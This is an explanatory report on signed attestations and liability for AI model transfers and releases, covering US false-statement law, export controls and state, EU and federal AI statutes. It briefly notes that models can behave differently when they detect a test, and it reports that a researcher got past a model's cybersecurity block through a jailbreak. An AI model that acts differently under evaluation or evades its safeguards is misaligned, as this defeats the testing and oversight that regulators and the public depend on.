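# Signed Statements About AI Model Transfers and Releases, and Whether Personal Liability Keeps Them True

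## What an attestation is and when a false one can be punished

An attestation is a formal statement of fact by a named person or company. Someone else relies on it, and the law can punish a false one. Customs declarations and tax returns are examples. In artificial intelligence, companies make attestations when they transfer or release a model. A transfer gives a particular recipient the model's weights, access to the model, or the controlled chips that run it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. A release makes the model available to customers or the public, as a service or as weights to download. Officials want signed statements because they cannot easily check where a file has gone or what happened inside a company's testing programme.

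An attestation raises three separate questions: whether the statement is true, whether the signer believed it, and whether anyone else could find out. An officer can sign a false statement in good faith, and a lie about a test that nobody outside the company can repeat may never be discovered. The general law on false statements depends mostly on what the signer believed, so a false statement alone is rarely enough for a conviction.

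### The parts of an attestation

An attestation has five parts. The signatory is the person who signs, for themselves or for a company. The claim is the sentence that is true or false. A qualifier, most often "to the best of my knowledge", may limit the claim. A licensing office, regulator, customer or other party relies on the claim. The penalty for a false claim is a fine, a ban or a prison term.

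Adding "to the best of my knowledge" to "This file is the model we tested" turns a claim about the file into a claim about what the signatory knows. The qualified statement is true even if the file is the wrong one, as long as the signatory had no idea. How much this protects the signatory depends on the law. If prosecutors must prove that the signatory knew the claim was false, the qualifier adds almost no protection, because an honest mistake is not a crime under such a law anyway. If the law also punishes careless mistakes, the qualifier can excuse nearly all of them, unless the drafter adds a duty to check, as in "to the best of my knowledge after reasonable inquiry".

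A single line of text can subject a false statement to the penalty for perjury. Where a federal rule requires or permits a sworn statement, the U.S. Code's *Unsworn declarations under penalty of perjury* lets a person instead sign and date a declaration "under penalty of perjury that the foregoing is true and correct", with the same force as an oath. Someone who signs outside the United States must add that the declaration is made under American law. The standard forms for signing inside and outside the country both state that the declaration is true, without a qualifier.

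A voluntary commitment, such as "we will test every model before release", can look like an attestation, but it is a promise about future conduct, and breaking it does not turn it into a false statement of fact. It may still have legal weight. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry force through American negligence law, because courts judge a defendant by reasonable practice and not merely by what the industry usually does. But a negligence suit generally requires that someone has already been harmed, while a false attestation can be an offence as soon as it is signed.

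A licence condition is a rule that an authority imposes on the holder of a permission. The same words can serve as both a condition and a claim. If a recipient declares that it will use a model only for medical research, and means it, but uses the model for something else a year later, it has broken the condition, but its declaration was honest when it signed. In an audit opinion, someone other than the original signatory examines records or systems and signs a conclusion about them.

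### Six claims by one officer

Take an invented developer that sends the weights of its newest model to a foreign data centre, which another company runs, and two months later releases the model to the public. One of the developer's officers signs six claims:

1. This file is the model that the developer tested.
2. The developer trained the model with 3 × 10^26 operations of computation.
3. The developer ran the twelve tests on the attached list.
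4. The tests gave the attached results.
5. The model cannot give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon.
6. The recipient will use the model only for medical research.

The first four are factual claims that records made before the signature could settle, though some are harder to settle than others. For claim 1, the developer can compute a short digital fingerprint of each file and compare the two. The computation figure in claim 2 depends on a counting rule, such as whether abandoned training runs count, and the rule matters because legal duties depend on the total. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) notes thresholds of 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53. A developer near either threshold has a reason to prefer the rule that keeps its total below it. Claims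 3 and 4 leave some room for interpretation, because "ran" can cover a test that crashed halfway and someone had to decide how to score the answers.

Claim 5 is a judgement, because no log can show that a model lacks a capability. The officer infers this from tests that failed to find the capability, and the inference is only as good as the effort that went into the tests. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test, a problem Vishwarupe and colleagues cite from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. The word "serious" also needs a threshold. For a claim that outside testers found no added help with weapons above a threshold, Vishwarupe and colleagues write that a reader would need the test protocol, the threshold with the reasons for it, and the scope of the test set. They add that developers almost never publish the protocol or the reasons. Without these, two honest experts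 could look at the same model and disagree about whether claim 5 is true.

The same paper separates descriptive claims (the model scored a certain percentage) from normative ones (the model is safe enough) according to how the claim is used. A score reported alone is descriptive, but it counts as normative once someone cites it to support a decision to release. Claim 4 can therefore become claim 5 without a change of wording if the officer attaches the test results to a release notice and lets readers conclude that the model is safe enough.

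Claim 6 is a prediction about someone else's conduct, so it is not yet true or false on the day of signing. But it also implies that the officer currently expects the recipient to keep to medical research, and an officer who has seen a military contract on the recipient's desk is lying about that expectation. The recipient is in a better position to sign, since it can at least report its own intention.

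### Degrees of fault

Suppose claim 3 is false because the team skipped the last of the twelve tests. Whether the law can punish the officer depends on the degree of fault it requires.

Under strict liability, an officer who signs a false statement is liable even if she read every log and an engineer had forged one of them. Under negligence, she is liable only if she failed to take the care that a reasonable person in her position would have taken, for example by signing without opening the logs. Following common practice is not a complete defence. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none either, but the court found a breach of duty because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost without it. By the same reasoning, an officer who could have compared two file fingerprints in a minute would struggle to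 excuse a false claim 1 by pointing out that nobody in the industry does so.

An officer is reckless if she sees a risk and takes it anyway, for example if the head of testing has told her that the twelfth test is in trouble and she signs without asking how it ended. She acts knowingly if she has seen the gap in the log and still signs. If she tells her staff not to send her the logs because she suspects what is in them, her case falls somewhere between the two, and American courts often treat her as if she knew.

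In prosecutions for false statements to the federal government, wilfulness generally means that the defendant also knew the conduct was unlawful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024), an overview by the research arm of the US Congress. An officer who knew about the skipped test but sincerely took "ran the tests" for an accepted shorthand would be hard to prosecute. Each stricter standard spares more honest people, but it also makes ignorance more useful to the officer.

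### Perjury, section 1001 and the False Claims Act

Besides narrower laws on exports and model releases, three general federal laws can reach a false attestation.

Perjury is the oldest of these offences. Under the U.S. Code's *Perjury* (2024) chapter, a person commits it by wilfully stating under oath, or signing under penalty of perjury, a material matter "which he does not believe to be true". The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and the law also covers signatures made abroad. A declaration signed under penalty of perjury may support a charge even if the law did not require anyone to swear to it. The Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, a page from an archived manual for prosecutors, cites an appeals court for this view but describes the case law as extremely limited. Because perjury requires disbelief, an officer who sincerely thinks the model is harmless does not commit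 it by signing claim 5, even if her reasons are weak.

Section 1001 of the federal criminal code, *Statements or entries generally*, does not require an oath. It covers anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement, uses a false document or conceals a material fact in any matter within federal jurisdiction. The prison term is again up to five years, or eight if the offence involves terrorism. The Congressional Research Service gives the maximum fine as $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation, or twice the gain or loss if that is more. It adds that courts have convicted corporations under section 1001 but rarely, if ever, of perjury in testimony.

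An officer also acts "knowingly" if she deliberately avoids finding out whether a statement is false when she suspects it probably is. To be "material", the statement only needs a natural tendency to influence the decision; the prosecutor does not have to show that the licensing office relied on it. A later correction does not cancel the offence, although a very quick one may weaken the proof of materiality. The officer's knowledge is judged at the time she made the statement. If she signed honestly and her team discovers a month later that a test was broken, the discovery does not make her original statement an offence, and any duty to correct it has to come from another rule.

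Jurisdiction is a more awkward limit for AI. Several courts have applied section 1001 to statements made to state agencies or private bodies in matters that involved federal money or regulation, but one appeals court refused to extend it to a statement made to a private contractor. The law plainly covers a declaration to a federal export office, but probably not a safety report that a developer files only with a state, under state law, or posts on its own website. Prosecutions are also uncommon. TRAC, a research organisation that compiles federal enforcement records, lists 218 prosecutions and 190 convictions under section 1001 across all agencies in fiscal year 2026 up to March. That is a small number for a law that covers almost any written statement to the federal government, though it doesn't show how many lies went unnoticed.

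A misleading statement can escape both criminal laws if it is literally true. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the classic perjury case, Bronston was asked under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one, which was true but hid the fact that he had also had one himself. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction because it was the questioner's job to ask a more precise question. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), a man had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans but told the collectors that he had borrowed $110,000, the size of the first loan. The justices held unanimously that the statute against false statements to influence federal banking bodies does not cover statements that are misleading but true. They gave the example of a surgeon who tells a patient that he has done a hundred of these operations without mentioning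 that ninety-nine of the patients died.

The invented officer could mislead in a similar way with claim 1 if the file is identical to the one her team tested, but the team ran its tests with safety filters that the foreign data centre does not have. *Thompson* does not settle that case, because section 1001 has broader wording and also punishes concealment. But concealment is a crime there only if some law or regulation required the officer to disclose the fact. The wording of the form therefore matters a good deal. Thompson conceded that his answer would have been false if he had been asked whether he borrowed $269,000, the balance on his invoice with interest. The question "did you test these weights without filters?" leaves the officer much less room to mislead than a blank space for a description of the testing.

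The False Claims Act is a civil law that applies when someone uses a false statement to seek payment or property from the federal government, or to avoid paying what they owe it. Its standard of fault is lower. The U.S. Code's *False claims* section defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and it requires no proof of intent to defraud. The defendant owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for the violation. If the developer used claims 3 and 4 to sell its model to a federal agency, and the agency lost $10 million because they were false, the developer would owe $30 million before penalties. A defendant who reports the violation within 30 days of learning of it, before any proceedings begin, and cooperates fully may owe only double the loss. Private persons, including employees, can sue in the government's name.

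Vague terms protect a signatory less under the False Claims Act than in a criminal trial. Under section 1001, a person cannot be convicted for a false answer to a fundamentally ambiguous question. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023), pharmacies had billed public health programmes under a rule about "usual and customary" prices. The Court held that the ambiguity of the phrase did not by itself show that the pharmacies lacked knowledge, which depends on what a defendant actually knew and believed. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Addresses Scope of False Claims Act’s Knowledge Requirement* (2023) explains that the justices rejected a lower court's view that a reasonable reading of an unclear rule was enough to clear a defendant. An officer who privately thought that the model did offer "serious help" with a weapon could not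 defend claim 5 with a more convenient definition that her lawyers found afterwards.

The Act does not cover mere carelessness, and neither do the two criminal laws. A federal appeals court wrote in a 1999 opinion, excerpted by the legal research service Alexi, that neither negligence nor an innocent mistake is enough. The Act also does not apply to a developer that neither seeks money or property from the federal government nor owes it any, however false the developer's attestation is.

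## What is stated when models, access or chips are transferred

Unlike the general laws on false statements, American export law obliges people to correct a statement that has become untrue, and it can penalise a company for an honest mistake. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. The rules apply to exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) defines a transfer as a change in end use or end user, so one can take place without any chips moving.

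### The steps of an export

Take an invented American company that wants to sell 2,000 advanced AI chips to a Malaysian data centre.

The exporter first classifies the chips under the Commerce Control List, where code 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The right code depends largely on a chip's total processing performance (TPP), a rating of how much computation it can do per second. The exporter normally classifies the chips itself, often from the manufacturer's figures, though it can ask BIS for a ruling. If the manufacturer's figure is wrong and the exporter ships without a required licence, the exporter has committed a violation.

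BIS is stricter with the factories that make and package chips. These factories must presume that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090 unless they can show otherwise. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a November 2026 rule left them fewer ways to show this when BIS has not approved or authorised the chip's designer.

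*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the same November rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia because of a higher risk of diversion. An authorised person signs the licence application for the exporter. The application names the buyer and the end user and describes the end use, so the exporter vouches for some facts it knows directly and others it has only heard from its customer, and BIS can hold it responsible for both.

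The recipient signs an end-use statement, for which the standard form is BIS-711. The buyer and the final recipient state what they will do with the items and in which country. They certify the facts "to the best of our knowledge" and promise to report any change in those facts or their intentions. A lie on the form breaks American law even if the signer works in Kuala Lumpur, but American prosecutors may never get the signer into court. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can instead put the recipient on its Entity List, which bars a company from receiving controlled American goods without a licence. BIS says a foreign company can be listed for training models that could support Chinese weapons or military intelligence programmes, even if it has broken no export rule.

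An exporter that has a signed form from the buyer still has to act on warning signs. If the Malaysian buyer was founded three months ago, has no website and wants the chips delivered to a freight forwarder, the exporter has to resolve its doubts before it ships. Under the regulations, as under section 1001, deliberately avoiding the facts can count as knowledge of them. Keeping the buyer's statement on file is no defence if the exporter had good reason to disbelieve it.

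After delivery, BIS officers can visit the data centre to see whether the chips are there and who uses them. The regulations also treat every statement to BIS as continuing in effect, so a signatory who learns that a material fact or intention has changed must tell BIS in writing. Section 1001 imposes no such duty. If the Malaysian buyer honestly declares a medical use and later rents the chips to a weapons laboratory, failing to report the change violates the regulations.

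### Penalties for a false export statement

Under the Export Control Reform Act, a person who wilfully breaks the export rules faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation and up to 20 years in prison, four times the usual maximum for perjury or a section 1001 offence. Prosecutors have used the export laws against people accused of diverting AI chips.

Civil penalties do not require proof of intent. The Act sets the maximum per violation at $300,000, adjusted for inflation (about $374,000 in 2025), or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If the 2,000 chips cost $30,000 each, the sale is worth $60 million and the civil penalty could reach $120 million. BIS can also revoke licences and ban a company or a person from exporting.

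An honest but wrong statement can therefore cost the company a lot of money, while the officer who signed it faces no risk of prison. BIS can also bring a civil case against an individual, but prison requires proof of wilfulness, which is as hard to obtain here as under section 1001.

### The AI diffusion rule and its control on model weights

The Biden administration first added AI model weights to the Commerce Control List in January 2025, through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI diffusion rule. The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models (those whose weights the developer had not published) trained with 10^26 or more operations. Exporters needed a licence to send these weights anywhere in the world unless an exception applied. BIS reasoned that a model's design and code are often public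 or fairly easy to reconstruct, whereas training a new set of weights is much harder.

The threshold could also rise. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, exempts a model if its training took fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks. If the best open model was as good as a typical closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a developer could have exported closed weights trained with 2 × 10^26 operations without a licence. To classify its own weights, the developer had to count its training operations and estimate how many it would take to match the best open model. Honest experts could disagree about that estimate, and the rule let developers ask BIS to confirm it.

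Three licence exceptions relied on different kinds of statement. The first, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, covered companies based in the United States or one of 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Before receiving chips in one of those places, a company signed a one-time certificate agreeing not to pass them to prohibited users, move them to companies from outside the group, or rent them to such companies for training controlled models. The certificate consisted almost entirely of promises about future conduct. The exception also allowed companies from the group to store model weights in most of the world if the facility met certain security standards. But the rule did not require the recipient of weights to sign the certificate, even though weights are easier to copy than chips.

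The exception for Low Processing Performance let a company in most countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The recipient certified that it had not already reached the limit. No single exporter could check this factual claim, because the total included shipments from every other supplier. BIS was better able to check it, because exporters had to send it a copy of each certificate. The third exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, was for factories and warehouses, and the exporter had to keep a count of the items entering and leaving each site.

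Data-centre operators could also apply for approval in advance as a "validated end user", which let them receive chips without a licence for each shipment. BIS asked much more of these operators. According to AGORA, an approved operator had to:

- have no ties to the military or intelligence users that the export rules define
- get permission before training a controlled model outside the allied group or for a company from outside it
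- keep controlled weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them
- report its chips to BIS twice a year, keep records for five years and allow inspections
- obtain an annual attestation from an accredited outside assessor that it met federal security standards.

Operators that applied for approval in a single country also had to list their customers and explain how they could verify that chips had not left that country. One method suggested in the rule was measuring how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers. An operator that broke these conditions could lose its approval and future licences, on top of the ordinary penalties. The conditions did not apply to the intentional publication of weights, so a developer could avoid all of the rules on storage and access by posting the model for anyone to download.

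BIS never enforced any of this. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule and told its staff not to enforce it, but it did not take the legal steps to repeal it. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the announcement. Its *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect and that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned exporters that the government has five years to bring a case, so a company that relied on the announcement still faced some legal risk.

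The formal repeal on 19 November 2026 removed entry 4E091, the first two licence exceptions and the approval scheme for data centres, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It kept the manufacturing exception. Without 4E091, the list of controlled items has no entry for model weights, and a developer that sends them abroad does not have to certify their training computation under that entry.

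### Certifications for H200-class chips sold to China

Statements about chips have become more detailed in the meantime. On 15 January 2026 a separate BIS rule opened a route for selling China chips of roughly the power of Nvidia's H200. BIS had presumed that it would refuse such applications. Under the new rule it considers them case by case if the chip is below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth and the applicant can certify or show several things:

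- American customers have enough supply, and making chips for China will not take factory capacity away from them.
- The total processing performance of the chips sold to China will be no more than half of what the seller ships of the same product to customers in the United States.
- The Chinese recipient screens its customers, prevents unauthorised remote use and will not use the chips for military purposes.
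- An independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chip's performance.

BIS can settle the claim about volume from the seller's own sales records. The claim about factory capacity is harder to check, because it compares what the factories will make with what they would have made without the Chinese orders. The laboratory test gives BIS evidence from someone other than the seller, but only about the chip. The seller has to rely on the recipient for information about what happens inside a Chinese data centre, and American officials cannot inspect a site in China without the Chinese government's cooperation. The certification is weakest on how the chips are used, which matters most for national security, since a chip can meet its specification and still end up in military use.

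### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies can use chips they do not possess by renting computing power from a data centre in another country. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), American rules before November 2026 already required licences for sending advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies from China and certain other countries wherever they operated. The rules covered renting less clearly.

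The November rule requires a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100 chips) to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked sites. The limit also applies if a local company rents the chips to train models for a Chinese company, so the exporter has to ask about its customer's customers.

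Under the rule, exporters have to collect information about how the data centre checks its customers and who owns or controls them. According to Holland & Knight, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the missing information as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before it ships. On either account, leaving the question out of the form does not protect the exporter.

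The duties also continue after the sale. The exporter must tell the recipient that a later switch to the restricted use needs permission from BIS, and the data centre's owner or operator must apply for it. Data centres that already served restricted customers above the limit have 90 days to seek and obtain a licence. An exemption covers computing used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, but the parties must submit a report to use it. Exclusive use is difficult to check because the same chips can also train language models.

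BIS also says that its older rules already required a licence for chips sent to a data centre that a Chinese company mainly used remotely, and it advises companies that broke this requirement to come forward. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. An exporter that honestly told its customers in 2024 that no licence was needed may now find that BIS considers the shipment a violation. Its good faith would protect its officers from criminal charges much better than it would protect the company from civil ones.

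### The Anthropic letters of June 2026

The Commerce Department applied export law directly to AI models five months before it removed model weights from the control list. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company would need a licence to give its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

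The concern was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic had blocked Fable 5 from cybersecurity tasks, and a researcher at Amazon had reportedly found a way past the block. Anthropic considered the order disproportionate. It said it could not cut off access for foreign nationals alone at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

A second letter on 26 June partly lifted the restriction. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The letter exempted the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. It left the restriction on Fable 5 in place.

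Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In the letter quoted by The Indian Express (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks from the models, "work diligently" with the government on standards and releases, and inform the government of malicious activity.

These undertakings are promises rather than attestations. "Work diligently" has no clear test, and the quoted passage mentions no penalty. The words are Lutnick's account of what Anthropic agreed to, and no named officer at the company signed them as a statement of fact. If Anthropic later failed to report an attack, the government could impose a new licence requirement, but it would struggle to prosecute anyone for a false statement. An attestation would read more like "Anthropic has reported every case of malicious use that it found before today". Someone would have to sign that sentence,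 and records could show it to be false.

The letters also started a dispute about whether giving someone access to a model is an export. Customers of Fable 5 send requests to Anthropic's servers and receive answers, while the weights stay on the servers. The argument for treating this as an export builds on the regulations' existing concept of a "deemed export", under which showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if both people are in the same American office. As Reddie explains the reasoning, access to a model could count in the same way if the model can give a user the same help as controlled technical knowledge.

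The law firm Mayer Brown raises several objections in an article on Mondaq (2026). BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the technology or source code, and the three opinions were still on its website. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the June letter did not name such an item. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported the bill. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order, partly on the ground that it exceeded the department's powers.

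Under existing law the objectors have the better argument, mainly because BIS's own published advice supports them. The November rule regulates the chips in data centres and how their owners use them, so it did not settle the question. The June letter relied on the department's powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence, rather than on entry 4E091, so removing that entry does not clearly prevent a similar letter to another developer.

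Treating access as an export would change who has to make statements and how often. Every new account could then be an export, and a developer would need to know each user's nationality. An ordinary sign-up form would become an end-use statement. Anthropic turned off its models for everyone, which suggests that it lacked user information it could trust for this purpose.

### Private end-use statements

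Developers also ask for end-use statements, usually through the licence when the weights are open. Users accept the terms of Meta's Llama licence by clicking a button or by using the model, and the attached policy forbids military, weapons and espionage uses, among others. Meta can end the licence of a user who breaks the terms and require that user to delete the model. But the licence contains no procedure for checking the use beforehand, and Meta cannot delete a copy on someone else's computer. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on an older Llama model despite the ban. Other developers ask for no such promise. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which does not restrict what people use the model for.

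Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, lets developers require users to share contact details and answer questions before downloading a model. Meta's forms for Llama have asked for a name, date of birth, country and employer. The answers are factual claims, unlike a promise to obey the licence. The developer can review each request by hand or choose automatic approval, which gives the user the file without anyone reading the answers first. A false answer goes to a private company, so section 1001 would not normally apply. The developer would have to rely on contract law or persuade a prosecutor that the lie was fraud.

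Trusted-access programmes involve more checking. OpenAI began one, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 for cybersecurity work. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of a team. An identity check shows who the user is, but not why they want to find a flaw in a program. A security researcher and a criminal may send the same request, so OpenAI also monitors use for signs of abuse.

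Governments can also become involved in these private checks. The Indian Express reports that in June 2026 OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, after talks with the American government. Mondaq quotes an announcement in which a developer, on the same day as Lutnick's second letter, said it had shared its partners' participation with the government. Officials then know which organisations have access, but not what those organisations' employees do with the model. The provider is better placed to find that out because the requests pass through its own servers, and it can close the account of a partner that lied. Once it has handed over the weights, it can no longer monitor requests or cut off access in this way.

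## What developers must state when they release a model

Laws on releasing a model deal mainly with how the developer tested it and much less with who will use it. California already has such a law, set out in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will require nearly the same statements from January 2027. The European Union regulates these models through its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice. In Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that would create federal duties.

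None of these texts requires anyone at the developer to sign the safety claims personally, and the penalties for a false claim fall on the company. The texts differ more in the degree of fault they require and the size of the penalty. The two state laws define a "large" developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| | Statement required | Who must sign | Fault needed for a false statement | Maximum penalty | Who enforces | Status in December 2026 |
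|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Public report on uses and restrictions; large developers add risk assessments and results | Nobody | Close to negligence: honest and reasonable statements are exempt | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | State attorney general | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as California | Nobody | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, for large developers only | State attorney general | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
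| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | Technical documentation on request; developers that sign the code also send in a model report | No named person | Intent or negligence | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | Public report on uses, restrictions, risk assessments and results | Nobody at the developer | Knowledge | $1 million per violation per day | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in | In committee; a sponsor is rewriting it |

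### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). The definition doesn't mention abandoned runs.

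Every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report before or at release. It gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise four more things:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators took part
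- what else it did to follow its safety framework, the published rules by which it tests models and acts on the results.

The developer can put all of this in its system card, the long technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

In this report, the developer has to summarize only two of the six claims that the officer signed in the invented example: which tests it ran and what they showed. It doesn't have to give the computation figure or confirm that the released file is the one it tested. It also doesn't have to declare that the model cannot help with a weapon, unless one of its own assessments reached that conclusion.

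The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. A developer could therefore truthfully report finding no catastrophic risk in a model that might help someone kill 40 people.

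SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also forbids large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their safety frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but unreasonable statement can still violate it. An officer who made an honest mistake because she never looked at the test logs could put the company in breach, even though section 1001 would not cover her mistake.

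California's legislators softened these rules before passing them. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments added the exemption for reasonable good-faith statements and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. In the final text, the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller developers, but the penalty section covers only large ones. A company that has raised billions but had revenue of $400 million last year could therefore lie about its model without facing a civil penalty under SB 53.

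A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that companies now have a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The objection has some force because the ban extends beyond the transparency report to interviews and blog posts, where a company can stay silent. But a large developer must include its risk assessments in the report, so the law still obliges it to publish something that others can check.

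New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act copies California's transparency report and false-statement rule almost word for word, including the gap for smaller developers. But it raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations and requires large developers to describe their safety frameworks "in detail". It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements.

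### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, most of what a developer states about its testing goes to regulators, not the public. A developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested its model, including the computation used, and give it on request to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The strictest rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, evaluate the model for systemic risks and reduce those it finds.

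The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out these duties in more detail. A developer that signs it agrees to send the AI Office a model report around the time of release. The report describes the model, the risks the developer examined, the evaluations it ran and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The last item is a judgement, like the officer's claim that the model cannot help a novice make a weapon, but here the developer has to explain its reasoning.

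The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks these rules or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. The maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in annual turnover is €600 million. In California, the maximum for a single violation is $1 million, which is a very small sum for a company of that size.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would oversee it. The bill uses the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations but defines a large developer differently, as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years.

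Section 4(d) requires every frontier developer to produce a transparency report before or at deployment. The required subjects are mostly the same as California's: intended use, restrictions, each risk assessment under the developer's safety framework, the results of those assessments, and the role of outside evaluators. Only large developers must have a framework, so a smaller one may have no assessments to report.

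The bill defines deployment broadly, as making a model available for someone else to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. In the invented example, sending the weights to the foreign data centre would probably count as deployment if the company running the centre could use or copy the model. The report would be due at the transfer, two months before the public release. If the developer supplied the model under confidentiality rules for security reasons, it could delay publishing the report until a wider release but would have to send it to the Under Secretary by the day of the transfer. SB 53 defines deployment in nearly the same way but doesn't allow this delay.

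A developer must also publish a new report when it makes a "substantial modification". The definition covers significant changes in how a developer deploys a model that make a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, such as releasing its weights. Suppose a developer has offered a model only through its own servers and now wants to post the weights for download. The model is unchanged, so the developer might argue under SB 53 that it isn't releasing a "substantially modified version". That argument would be much weaker under the FRONTIER Act, but the developer could still claim that it didn't need a new assessment because the original one had considered the release of the weights. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to set criteria for such cases.

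Section 4(e) forbids a developer to "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" in the report, or to convey a false impression, about any subject the report must cover. The ban on false impressions would cover statements that are misleading but literally true, like those in *Bronston* and *Thompson*. If a developer tested its model with safety filters and released it without them, it could not defend its list of test scores by showing that every score was correct. The section also does not require the falsehood to be material.

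In other ways section 4(e) is narrower than the state laws. It doesn't cover interviews, blog posts or subjects that the report can leave out, such as the amount of computation used in training. It also applies only to knowing violations, so an honest but careless statement would not violate it. Like the state laws, the bill exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but this adds little protection when the developer already has to know that a statement is inaccurate to violate the section. The exemption may matter more for false impressions, for example if a developer describes a dangerous test vaguely so that nobody can copy it.

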